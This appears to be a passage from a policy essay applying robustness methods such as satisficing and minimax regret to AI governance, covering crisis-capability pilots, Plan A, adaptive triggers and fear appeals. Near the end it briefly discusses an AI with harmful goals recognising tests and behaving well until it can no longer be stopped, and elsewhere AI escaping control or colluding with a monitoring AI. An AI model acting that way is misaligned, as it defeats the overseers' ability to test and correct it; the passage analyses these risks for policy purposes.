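The agency was also lucky, because it expected local water to become cheaper than imports, so many early improvements would save money even if the climate didn't get drier. AI planners can't usually expect one option to be best in every future, because most restrictions on AI would have drawbacks in futures where they turned out to be unnecessary.

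Other water planners have adopted similar methods. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* reports that the district has used them since 2010 to test its long-term plans. This shows that the methods are practical, but it isn't evidence that they improved the district's decisions.

### Satisficing and minimax regret

Suppose a government is deciding whether to monitor AI companies lightly, build up its capacity to evaluate AI systems and respond to emergencies, or strictly limit AI development. It considers three scenarios. The losses below are invented and include both the harm from AI and the cost of the policy.

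| Action | Slow progress | Continued progress | Rapid, dangerous progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Evaluation and response capacity | 10 | 12 | 60 |
| Strict limits on development | 40 | 30 | 35 |

Each action is best in a different scenario, so the government can't use the table alone to choose one. It also needs a test of robustness.

Satisficing means looking for an action that meets a stated standard rather than the best possible action. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, trace the idea to Herbert Simon's work in 1956. Planners can count the scenarios in which each action meets the standard, as the water researchers did with their $3.75 billion limit.

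Which actions pass depends on the standard the government sets. If it can tolerate a loss of 15, response capacity passes in two scenarios, light monitoring passes in one, and strict limits pass in none. If it can tolerate 40, only strict limits pass in all three. If it can tolerate 60, response capacity does too. The government should therefore set its standard before it sees the table, and base it on a specific reason, such as the point at which hospitals could no longer treat everyone.

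Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage introduced in 1951, means choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest. Planners calculate the regrets by subtracting the lowest loss in each column from every loss in that column. The lowest losses here are 5, 12 and 35.

| Action | Regret if slow | Regret if continued | Regret if rapid and dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring | 0 | 8 | 65 | 65 |
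| Evaluation and response capacity | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Strict limits on development | 35 | 18 | 0 | 35 |

Response capacity is the best choice under minimax regret, but strict limits are the best choice under maximin, which guards against the largest loss. The largest loss is 40 with strict limits, 60 with response capacity and 100 with light monitoring. The two tests give different results because the loss of 40 occurs in the slow scenario, where the government could have lost only 5, and maximin doesn't take that difference into account.

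The choice of test matters more in some real planning problems than in others. McPhail and colleagues compared how different tests ranked pairs of options in three water-management cases. Maximin and minimax regret ranked 98 percent of the pairs the same way for flood protection at Lake Como in Italy, but only 46 percent for the water supply of Adelaide in Australia. Many of Adelaide's options failed completely in their worst scenario, so they tied under maximin but could still be ranked using minimax regret.

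McPhail and colleagues advise choosing the test to fit the problem. Satisficing suits a firm requirement, such as keeping a city supplied with water, and regret suits planners who also worry about spending too much on things they won't need. For AI, a government could use satisficing to plan how to keep the power grid running and regret to decide how tightly to regulate companies.

### Regret that nobody discovers

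When people use regret to compare actions, they usually assume they will later find out which scenario they were in. That may not happen with AI. A government that strictly limits AI development might never learn whether rapid, dangerous progress would have occurred without the limits.

Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, examines a rule that counts regret only when people discover that another action would have been better. Suppose the government would learn which scenario it was in if it chose light monitoring or response capacity, but not if it chose strict limits. Neither alternative is better than strict limits in all three scenarios, so a government that chose strict limits could never be sure it had made a mistake. Under Bonanno's rule, strict limits would therefore have no regret and be the preferred choice.

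Bonanno cites experiments in which people tended to prefer choices that kept them from finding out what they had missed. In one, people negotiating a signing bonus accepted lower offers when a deal would prevent them from learning what their best alternative was worth. Planners may feel the same temptation, but it is a poor reason to choose a policy, because the public loses any benefits of AI that the policy prevents, whether or not anyone can measure them. Planners should include these hidden losses when they calculate regret.

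### Bringing probabilities back

Suppose rapid, dangerous progress has probability *p* and the other two scenarios are equally likely. The expected loss with response capacity is then 11(1 − *p*) + 60*p*, or 11 + 49*p*. With strict limits it is 35 whatever *p* is, because the loss is 35 under rapid, dangerous progress and averages 35 in the other two scenarios (40 and 30). Strict limits therefore have the lower expected loss only if *p* is more than 24/49, or about 49 percent.

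Two advisers who put the chance of rapid, dangerous progress at 5 percent and 30 percent should both prefer response capacity to strict limits, so the government can choose between these two options without deciding which adviser is right. It still needs their views on the other scenarios, because if rapid, dangerous progress has a 5 percent chance, light monitoring has the lowest expected loss when the chance of slow progress is above about 74 percent.

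The 49 percent figure depends heavily on how bad the worst scenario is. If the government decides that its estimates in the third column were 100 times too low, the losses become 10,000, 6,000 and 3,500. The largest regret for response capacity rises from 25 to 2,500, while the largest regret for strict limits is still 35. Strict limits are now the best choice under minimax regret, as they already were under maximin. They also have a lower expected loss than response capacity whenever the probability of the third scenario is above about 1 percent. The advisers with estimates of 5 and 30 percent would still agree, but now on strict limits, and an adviser with an estimate of 0.1 percent would disagree with both.

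A much smaller increase than a factor of 100 also changes the result. Minimax regret switches to strict limits once the losses in the third column are more than 40 percent higher than in the original table. Few people could estimate the damage from an AI catastrophe that accurately, so a planner who uses minimax regret still has to decide how much weight the worst case should carry, but based on its size rather than its probability.

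But the size of a catastrophe affects regret only if policy can change the outcome. Suppose the losses in the third column are instead 10,000, 6,000 and 5,990, because strict limits are barely better than response capacity at preventing the disaster. The largest regret for response capacity is then 10, and it is again the minimax regret choice. Nordhaus made a similar point about asteroids that nobody could stop. Advocates of strict limits therefore have to show both that the danger is enormous and that the limits would work.

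### How a rejected option can change the choice

Another weakness of minimax regret is that its result can depend on an option nobody chooses. Suppose someone adds a complete halt to AI development to the original table, with losses of 90, 80 and 10. The lowest loss in the third scenario falls from 35 to 10, so the largest regret for response capacity rises from 25 to 50. The largest regret for strict limits remains 35, from the slow scenario, and the largest for the halt is 85. The choice under minimax regret therefore changes from response capacity to strict limits, even though the only change was adding a halt that is not chosen.

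A problem with minimax regret is that adding or removing an action can change how it ranks the others, because it measures each action against the best one available. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that this never happens with maximin, which ranks each action by its worst outcome.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that adding an option with the right costs can make any existing action the minimax regret choice, as long as that action has the lowest cost in at least one scenario. All three of the government's original actions meet that condition. The paper also proves that every regret-based rule has this weakness unless it amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities.

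Someone could exploit this by listing an extreme policy that they know the government will reject. For example, a supporter of strict limits could benefit from adding a halt to the list, even if no government could enforce one. A partial safeguard is that an option that isn't the best in any scenario leaves the other options' regrets unchanged. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a condition of this kind, under which options that are never strictly the best can't affect the choice. Reviewers can therefore focus on whether the options that are best in at least one scenario are feasible. If a halt is feasible, the government can reasonably consider what it would give up by not choosing it.

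A better reason to add options is to find one worth choosing. The government might build response capacity now and impose strict limits only if it sees a signpost of rapid, dangerous progress. Suppose this plan has losses of 11, 14 and 42 in the three scenarios. It isn't the best action in any of them, but its largest regret is 7, compared with 25 for response capacity alone. The water agency got a similar benefit from checking its reserves.

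The plan works only if the signpost appears in time. If the government misses it, the loss in the third scenario might be 61 and the largest regret 26, slightly worse than for response capacity alone. A water agency can measure its own reserves and see them fall over several years, but AI companies may keep their most capable systems secret, and the time between a clear warning and a crisis could be much shorter. Before relying on this plan, the government should therefore find out how quickly it could get the information and pass the limits.

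### A pilot for AI crises

The invented table gives an exact loss for every action in every scenario. The water researchers could calculate such figures, but AI planners don't have a tested model of how a crisis would unfold. In an August 2026 pilot, Mengesha and colleagues used rough ratings instead of calculated losses to compare the capabilities governments might need in a crisis.

The pilot covered four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI used to cause biological harm, and AI used in cyberattacks. For loss of control, the team built scenarios by combining three yes-or-no features: whether only a few people had access to the AI, whether the harm was tangible, and whether the AI had been improving itself. Four classes with eight combinations each would make 32 scenarios, but the published collection has 28 by one count and 29 by another.

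Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities, each pairing a government action with its target, such as containing an AI system by cutting off its deployment. They first asked whether a capability was relevant in a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They then rated its effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. From these ratings they calculated how often each capability satisfied five decision rules.

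| Decision rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst case | It is load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human survival |

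The "no-regret" rule here counts the scenarios in which a capability meets a minimum standard, so it is closer to satisficing than to the regret calculation in the loss table. It doesn't compare a capability with the best alternative, and a very expensive capability could still qualify.

Most of the rules produced similar rankings. Mobilizing government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly all of them. If a fuller study confirmed this, a government could start building these capabilities before agreeing on how likely each crisis was or how much risk to accept.

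The exception was the rule that counted only decisive capabilities. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while cutting off an AI system's deployment qualified in 32 percent, more than any other capability. Coordination helps a little in many crises but seldom ends one, while containment helps in fewer crises but is more likely to end them. A government that funds only the capabilities that are useful most often could therefore lack the means to stop the most dangerous systems.

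Mengesha and colleagues also looked for capabilities that only the worst scenarios required. Of the 13 capabilities they rated, nine were already useful in global catastrophes that did not threaten human survival. The other four were ways to contain computing power, AI models, their deployment and the infrastructure they run on. Protecting against the worst cases might therefore require only a few extra capabilities, at least among those they examined.

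In at least one loss-of-control scenario, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were both helpful and impossible to replace. This is a problem for any ranking that considers capabilities one at a time. If a response needs all 12, a government that buys only the top three may get very little protection in that scenario. It might do better to pay for a complete response to one kind of crisis than for a few popular capabilities from each.

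The evidence behind these findings is thin. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings themselves instead of surveying a large panel of experts. Only seven scenarios threatened human survival, so a different judgment about one of them could noticeably change the worst-case results. The team describes the numbers as illustrative and the rankings as tentative.

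The similarity between the rankings is also less surprising because four of the five rules count capabilities that are at least partly effective, using the same ratings, and then add other conditions. If the team overrated a capability's effectiveness, that capability could rank higher under all four. Only the fifth rule, which set a higher standard of effectiveness, gave a different ranking. McPhail and colleagues found the same pattern in water planning, where tests that processed the results in similar ways usually agreed. Agreement would be more convincing if it came from separate ratings by different groups of experts.

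Completing the ratings would take a lot of work because 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios make 1,820 pairs, and every relevant pair needs several judgments. The pilot shows that a small team can build the framework and that it raises useful questions, but governments can't yet use it to decide what to buy.

### Which futures count

Every test of robustness depends on which futures are listed, and leaving one out has the same effect on the choice as treating it as impossible. The government's table contains no scenario in which AI progress is rapid and goes well. Suppose the government adds one, with losses of 0 for light monitoring, 5 for response capacity and 80 for strict limits, because strict limits would delay new medicines and other benefits. The largest loss from strict limits is now 80, so even under maximin the choice changes to response capacity.

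Even when a computer generates hundreds of futures, someone still has to choose the ranges. In *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, Quinn and colleagues studied water users in the Colorado River Basin with four sets of futures: one based on recent history, one on climate projections, one on reconstructions of the distant past, and one wide enough to span the other three. The choice of set affected which uncertainties seemed most important and which users seemed best able to cope.

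The effect isn't always so serious. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) found that in a test case about managing a lake, different sets of scenarios greatly changed the options' robustness scores but had relatively little effect on how the options ranked. The choice of scenarios may therefore matter less to planners who only need to know which option is better than to those who want to know how often a plan will fail. But one test case can't show whether the same would be true of AI, where the scenarios differ far more from one another.

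Planners often begin by treating all the futures as equally likely. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) explains that they do so because they disagree about the likelihoods and plan to judge them later with the people affected. How much each possibility counts then depends on how the planners divide up the futures. In the government's original table, equal weights give an average loss of 27.3 for response capacity and 35 for strict limits. If the planners split rapid, dangerous progress into an accident and a deliberate attack, each with the same losses as before, the average for response capacity rises to 35.5. Strict limits now look slightly better, but only because the dangerous column counts twice.

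Minimax regret and maximin avoid this problem because copying a scenario doesn't change the largest regret or the largest loss. The AI pilot reports its results as shares of scenarios, so copies would change them. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that without explicit weights, the mix of scenarios in the collection determines how much each kind counts. Their scenarios fit the British government's Take-Off world much better than its Slow Burn world, where most of them could not happen. Officials who expect slow progress would have good reason to give many of the scenarios less weight.

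Weighting the scenarios requires the forecasts that the method was meant to avoid, but planners can limit how much they rely on them. They could recalculate the pilot's rankings twice, once with most of the weight on slow progress and once with most of it on a take-off. If international cooperation ranked near the top both times, officials wouldn't need to agree on a forecast before working on it. If containment ranked near the top only when a take-off had most of the weight, they would have to decide how likely a take-off was, or how much they were willing to spend in case it happened.

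## Sorting AI policies into robust and scenario-dependent ones

People with opposite forecasts for AI already agree on some policies. In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, a coauthor of AI 2027, and Sayash Kapoor, a coauthor of *AI as Normal Technology*, attended a two-day workshop meant to identify strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised when none emerged. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who also attended, then drafted a joint essay with authors from both camps, which Asterisk published in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

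Both camps want developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, which California's SB 53 already partly requires. They want independent auditors to test AI systems during and after training, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to have enough technical staff to follow what companies are doing. They would not let current AI control critical systems such as data centers or nuclear weapons. They also want governments to watch for a secret "intelligence explosion", in which a company uses AI to improve AI very quickly.

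The agreement ends at what the essay calls strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both camps accept that life would stop being normal if someone built and deployed such a system within ten years. AI 2027 considered this timeline more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build the system alone, because they think it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time.

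They therefore disagree about which protections will last. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland believe solving alignment is essential, because they expect other ways of controlling AI to fail as it becomes superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those other controls. The two camps would give different advice to an official dividing a budget between alignment research and, say, better defenses for the power grid.

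Some of the shared policies also mean different things to different authors. The essay recommends that companies share information about capabilities, safety incidents and the rules they give their models, but in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, Kokotajlo wants companies to publish basically everything about how they train AI. Legal scholars call agreement on a measure but not on the reasons for it "incompletely theorized". Such agreement lets people act quickly, but it can break down when someone has to write the actual rules.

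### The shared forecasts after a year

The authors all expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 people would still do most jobs and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. But in 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, mentions the result in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* and adds that even a summary of the model's reasoning took up 125 pages. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, though a mathematician worked on it with the AI.

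At least for mathematics, the prediction about discovery failed more than two years early. This counts more against the shared timetable than against Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. They expect slow contact with the real world to hold AI back, and mathematics largely avoids it because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. A new drug that AI had discovered and tested by itself would be much stronger evidence against their theory.

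The forecast about strong AGI has also lost some supporters. AI 2027 had only barely agreed with it, and by November 2026 some of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought a similar level of AI would more likely than not arrive before 2028.

Other predictions in the essay are worded so cautiously that no outcome could prove them wrong. The essay called it "possible" that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and said none of its authors would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

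Most of the policy list still holds. The case for auditors and whistleblowers never depended on AI being unable to prove theorems, and faster progress makes it more urgent for governments to have their own experts. The case for spreading AI through the economy has weakened most. It rests partly on helping people learn about AI's risks, and if AI improves faster, they have less time to learn from one generation before the next arrives. The list was also written for several more years of fairly normal progress. If that expectation was wrong, the measures are still worthwhile but may not be enough.

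### Investments for any date and bets on one

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. They think some investments would be useful whether it comes in 2030, in 2050 or through an entirely different technology. These include technical experts in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other strategies depend on the timetable. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense only if AGI will come soon, while waiting to see how the labor market responds makes sense only if it will come later.

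The first group looks a lot like the joint essay's list. The similarity is less reassuring because Kokotajlo and Narayanan both gave feedback on the RAND review.

Sarma and colleagues also don't apply a formal test of robustness, such as minimax regret or satisficing. Their "robust" investments hold up well if AGI comes later than expected, but can fail if it arrives within a few years because, as they concede, many of the preparations won't be ready. They therefore advise governments to begin immediately with whatever they can do quickly.

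They also recommend steady support for AI research, computing infrastructure and training, whatever a government believes about AI timelines. Such programs take years to produce results, and stopping and restarting them is expensive. This makes the support robust to uncertainty about timing, but not about danger. If faster progress makes people more likely to lose control of AI, the subsidies increase the risk of the outcome that evaluating AI systems is meant to prevent.

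### Economic policies for different speeds

*Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, groups nine economic policy ideas by how quickly AI might change the economy. Most came from outside economists and policy experts, and Anthropic presents them as starting points for research, not necessarily as its own positions.

| Scenario | What happens to workers | Ideas |
|---|---|---|
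| Nearly all | Effects may stay modest | Grants to employers for training, tax breaks for retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes, faster permits for data centers and power lines |
| Moderate | Many people lose jobs or earn less | Aid for displaced workers, starting at about $700 million a year, and taxes on computing power or AI output |
| Fast-moving | Job losses are dramatic and inequality grows | Public funds that own stakes in AI, value-added taxes, a low tax on business wealth |

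The policies in the first row are less robust than its label suggests. In *Scenario Scrutiny*, AI Futures Project imagines AI that automates all knowledge work, then asks where retrained workers would go. If AI can soon learn their new jobs too, the training has mostly wasted their time. Faster permits could speed up a dangerous race, an objection that also applies to RAND's steady support for AI. Anthropic would benefit directly from faster permits, but it also says taxes on AI deserve serious study, even though they would reduce its profits.

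In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a fuller framework for the United States, with responses for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above any historical peak. Anthropic acknowledges that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a permanent one worse by tying people's income more closely to having a job. Tax credits for companies that keep their workers might be an example. They could help people through two bad years, but they would be a poor way to support a population with little paid work left.

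The framework also shows that the policies to start first aren't always the ones people will need first. Anthropic wants the government to set up investment accounts for all working-age adults while unemployment is still about 5 percent. The accounts would do little for someone who lost a job the following year, but the money needs time to grow. If the government waited for mass unemployment, it would have almost nothing to pay out.

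A good economic model could help compare these policies, but the three scenarios that Anthropic released in September 2026 are not designed for that. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the scenarios leave out policy responses. They also estimate how much the economy could produce, but not whether people who had lost their jobs could afford to buy it.

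### Controlling AI or distributing it

Some policies do harm in the wrong scenario. Barak imagines that the arrival of AGI has gone badly and considers several possible causes. People might have used AI to cause a catastrophe, AI might have escaped human control, a few people might have seized power, or authoritarian countries might have come to dominate democracies. Barak's guess is a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up.

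Measures against misuse often restrict who can use the best AI, while measures against concentration of power often widen access to it. The table below applies Barak's reasoning to five measures.

| Measure | If terrorists try to misuse AI | If a few people try to seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the best models to governments and trusted companies | Helps | Harms |
| Let anyone download the best models | Harms | Helps |
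| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Helps | Little effect |
| Give legislators, courts and the press strong AI | Little effect | Helps |
| Research how to make AI trustworthy | Helps | Helps |

Only the last measure helps in both columns, because a court or newspaper that uses AI to check on a government needs to trust the AI. DNA screening and AI for the press are also fairly safe choices, since neither does much harm in the other scenario. Downloadable models are harder to sort. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* credits them with spreading innovation and preventing a concentration of power, but supports them only alongside strong defenses against misuse.

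The right balance can also depend on the type of attack. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it can fix bugs cheaply and monitor the networks of hospitals that can't afford security staff. This favors giving many people access. Barak is less sure about biological weapons and supports models that refuse to help with them, but thinks refusals only delay misuse because freely available models keep improving. Governments should use the delay to build other defenses, such as early detection of viruses and faster vaccines.

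In Barak's "hot mess" scenario, a restriction helps cause the disaster. After AI-related job losses and a terrorist attack that uses AI, the US government stops companies from releasing new models. The companies and the security agencies keep using them secretly, China starts its own secret program, and one side attacks while it believes it is ahead. One story can't show how likely this is, but it shows what officials should check before restricting access in an emergency.

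Barak advises keeping restrictions narrow and aiming them at specific, measurable risks. This is sensible for cyberattacks, which are common enough to count. The advice is harder to follow for AI that hides its goals, because the risk might not be measurable until too late. Barak considers hidden goals less likely because today's models tend to fail in ways related to their assigned task, without secretly pursuing an unrelated aim. One AI can therefore monitor another with little danger that they will conspire. Barak accepts that this could change as AI improves.

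### A delay until 2040

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's second large scenario, published in July 2026, addresses the control problem with a much bigger intervention, a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides could inspect. Together they would then raise the limit on AI capabilities, stopping in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems, working in heavily guarded data centers, would spend several years on alignment. If they succeeded, governments would eventually let AI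 block a few extreme actions, such as an unjustified nuclear launch, while people continued to make everyday policy.

The plan avoids a permanent halt because waiting has risks. Treaties can collapse, and Alexander notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could use the hidden 1.5 percent of chips to build superintelligence, though the group estimates this would take more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI might eventually need so little computing power that nobody could verify a ban.

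A failed delay could leave the world worse off than no delay, since both countries would have far more computing power when they started racing again. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent without a deal, 15 percent with a deal that lasts, and 70 percent with a deal that collapses into a faster race. The deal then reduces the overall risk only if its chance of lasting is above about 36 percent. If a collapse returned the risk to 50 percent instead, any chance of the deal lasting would reduce the overall risk.

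This is why Kokotajlo wants countries to destroy the data centers built since the deal if it breaks down. They would have to do so just when they trusted each other least, so the plan depends heavily on making that threat believable.

Plan A also assumes that superintelligence would be close without it. Alexander concedes that if only modest innovations are coming in the 2040s, "none of this really matters one way or the other". That is partly right, because a limit on AI's abilities does little harm if AI never reaches it. But the two countries would still have opened their data centers to each other's inspectors, given up research secrets and held back the search for better algorithms, so they would have some reason to regret the plan if AI progressed slowly.

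Very fast AI progress is a bigger problem. Alexander says the equipment to monitor data centers would take one to two years to prepare. By November 2026 the AI Futures Project thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, so the equipment might not be ready in time to prevent the race.

Skeptics reject the premise altogether. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to start. Lee sees a divide between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who don't.

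Barak takes the idea more seriously but warns that a pause can backfire. If companies had to stop training new models but could keep selling old ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended. A pause could also protect today's leading companies from new rivals. Barak was pleasantly surprised that Plan A includes open research and wide access to AI, which make it less of a pure control measure than most pause proposals.

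The plan's supporters don't promise that it would work. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people who wrote it give it or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo estimates roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He still prefers it because every alternative looks worse to him.

### Whether the robust list is too mild

People who expect a scenario like AI 2027 can reasonably object that policies everyone accepts will not be enough. The AI Futures Project makes this point about liability, the rule that companies must pay for harm their AI causes. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a model that speeds up its research fiftyfold but may not be safe, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain can continue and risk losing control, or stop and lose its lead. Liability has little influence on that choice, since the company might not exist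 to pay damages. Auditors and whistleblowers could reveal the problem, but someone would still need the power to stop both companies.

Defenders of a modest policy can reply that it only has to solve part of the problem. The AI Futures Project accepts this but suggests a test. Supporters should describe a scenario in which the policy makes a difference, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to distort their usual expectations to get there. Liability, for example, would work well in a scenario where companies release one carelessly made product after another and courts have time to respond.

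A better reply is that the mild measures make the strong ones possible. Plan A needs inspectors who understand data centers, officials who can judge whether an AI system is safe, and companies that already share information. A government that puts these in place now can use them whether or not it signs a deal with China. Research into equipment for verifying a deal is also useful either way, and it costs far less than the deal itself. But mild measures can also lead legislators to think they have dealt with the problem. Anyone who considers the severe case reasonably likely should want both the robust measures and a drafted plan for what comes after them.

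Some people think even Plan A is too mild. Replying to AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, which would make the controls on large data centers useless. The reader wanted governments to restrict the sharing of AI research. Kokotajlo answered that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but was open to a stricter plan if it had enough political support.

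This exchange shows that even transparency is robust only in some forms. Publishing the results of safety tests helps in almost any scenario. Publishing every training method could be disastrous if the reader is right about algorithms, but very valuable if the greater danger is a company building superintelligence in secret. The joint essay could endorse transparency unanimously partly because it didn't have to choose between these forms.

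Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement on broader goals. They argue that humanity needs a way of living with AI in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between rival powers to develop that way of living. Supporters and opponents of a pause could both accept these goals, so even if they agreed on them, governments would still have to decide which policies achieve them.

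### Plans that change with the evidence

Like the water agency that checked its reserves, a government can choose a first step and decide in advance what would make it change course. Planners call these possible sequences of actions adaptive pathways. For each pathway, they start with actions that make sense today, specify the conditions that would make those actions inadequate, and list the options that would replace them. They also choose signposts that show when those conditions are approaching.

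An if-then commitment goes further by promising a particular response. A company might promise that if tests show its model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has added specified safeguards. Sarma and colleagues note that leading AI companies have adopted safety frameworks that require stronger protections when a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. They think governments should also respond as soon as tests reveal dangerous capabilities, without waiting for companies to sell the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a path for government from transparency and independent evaluation to the authority to block dangerous deployments.

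Suppose a government hires evaluators now and drafts a law to limit AI development. If AI begins to complete several-week software projects on its own, companies must report how they use AI in their research. If AI then takes over more than half of AI research, a sign Sarma and colleagues also suggest watching for, the limits take effect. The plan should also include conditions for relaxing these measures. If neither sign has appeared by 2032, the government could drop the draft law and keep the evaluators.

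The second signpost would be hard to observe because the best evidence about how much research AI does is in companies' internal records, which, as Sarma and colleagues point out, outsiders can't see. A government that wants to use this signpost needs reporting rules first. The joint essay also says its writers were working on measurements that could distinguish their two futures before either arrives.

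Sarma and colleagues would rather use signposts to guide regular reassessment than treat them as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams, outgrown tests expected to last for years, and attracted huge numbers of users, but none of these milestones led to a dramatic change in policy. They conclude that thresholds are hard to define in advance, that people disagree about what it means when AI crosses one, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee.

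Their own list of indicators shows how quickly a threshold can stop being informative. In early 2026 it described leading models as well below expert level on the FrontierMath test, and the Riemann proof came later that year. An official who had waited for AI to match mathematicians on a test would have learned little about what AI could do to a power grid.

But the history of ignored milestones is weak evidence against if-then commitments, because governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed a bar exam. The same history could support making commitments, since without them people seem to get used to each new ability and carry on. Voluntary commitments have another weakness, which Anthropic describes in its discussion of slowing job losses. A company that slows down alone loses customers to those that don't, so a commitment is easier to keep when it applies to every company.

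### Triggers that come too late

Some triggers fail because the response comes too late. Since 1970, the United States has had a program that extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. According to Anthropic's framework, the program can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. During the pandemic, many states also took months to deliver emergency benefits through outdated computer systems.

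Suppose unemployment is 5 percent and starts rising by half a point a month, and a new aid program takes 18 months to set up. If the government waits until unemployment reaches 10 percent, it starts in month 10 and the aid arrives in month 28, when unemployment is 19 percent. To have the aid ready at 10 percent, the government would have to start building the program 8 months before the rise begins, so a trigger based on rising unemployment can't work. If unemployment rises by only a tenth of a point a month, a trigger at 8.2 percent is early enough.

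AI capabilities can change faster than unemployment. Kokotajlo estimated in early 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling every four months. If a government waited until AI could do a 40-hour task and then took two years to pass a law, at that rate the length would double six times, to 2,560 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

A lower threshold gives more warning but also causes more false alarms, and a government that has responded to several of them may ignore the next alarm. It can reduce this problem by starting with small responses, such as more frequent testing, and saving larger ones for stronger evidence. It can also respond faster by passing a law in advance that takes effect only when the threshold is met. Anthropic similarly suggests extending unemployment benefits automatically, by the same rule in every state.

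None of this helps if the sign never appears. Kokotajlo worries that a capable AI with harmful goals could recognize that people were testing it and behave well until they could no longer stop it. Barak expects some warning as long as companies monitor their models carefully throughout training. If Barak is right, a government can wait for evidence before imposing strict limits. But if Kokotajlo is right, a clean test result is very weak evidence of safety, and the government has to decide on the limits while still unsure whether it needs them.

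## Presenting severe outcomes and ranges to an audience

A government that acts before the evidence is clear has to explain its precautions to the people they will burden. It can describe the catastrophe it fears, give a range of possible outcomes, or do both. Researchers have tested all of these approaches, but mostly in messages about health, climate change and economic statistics. There are fewer experiments on messages about AI, and they are more recent.

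Most of these experiments measure persuasion, and few test whether people form accurate beliefs. If people raise their estimate of a danger from 2 to 10 percent after reading a message, they are better informed only if 10 percent is closer to the truth. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so the most persuasive message isn't necessarily the best one.

### Fear appeals and a response that works

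A fear appeal is a message meant to frighten people into following a recommendation. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples totaling 27,372 people. On average, people who saw a fear appeal moved 0.29 standard deviations further toward the recommended attitudes, intentions or behavior than people who saw a milder message or none. If someone picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the fear appeal would be closer to the recommendation about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if fear appeals had no effect.

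Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 when they included an assurance that people could carry out the recommendation or that it would work, and 0.21 when they included neither. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) examined the two assurances separately in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. A message about tetanus, for example, can stress that the vaccine works or that getting it is easy. Fear appeals with an assurance that the response works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those without one. Assuring people that they could carry out the recommendation made no clear difference. These figures come from comparing different experiments, so other features of the messages could explain part of the gap.

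In 21 samples where researchers used at least three levels of fear, highly frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones, though the estimate was imprecise. Stressing the reader's own risk seemed to matter more. Messages that stressed both this risk and how bad the danger was had an average effect of 0.39, compared with 0.23 for messages that stressed only how bad it was. In one experiment on breast cancer, some women read only that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease, while others also read "You also run that risk!"

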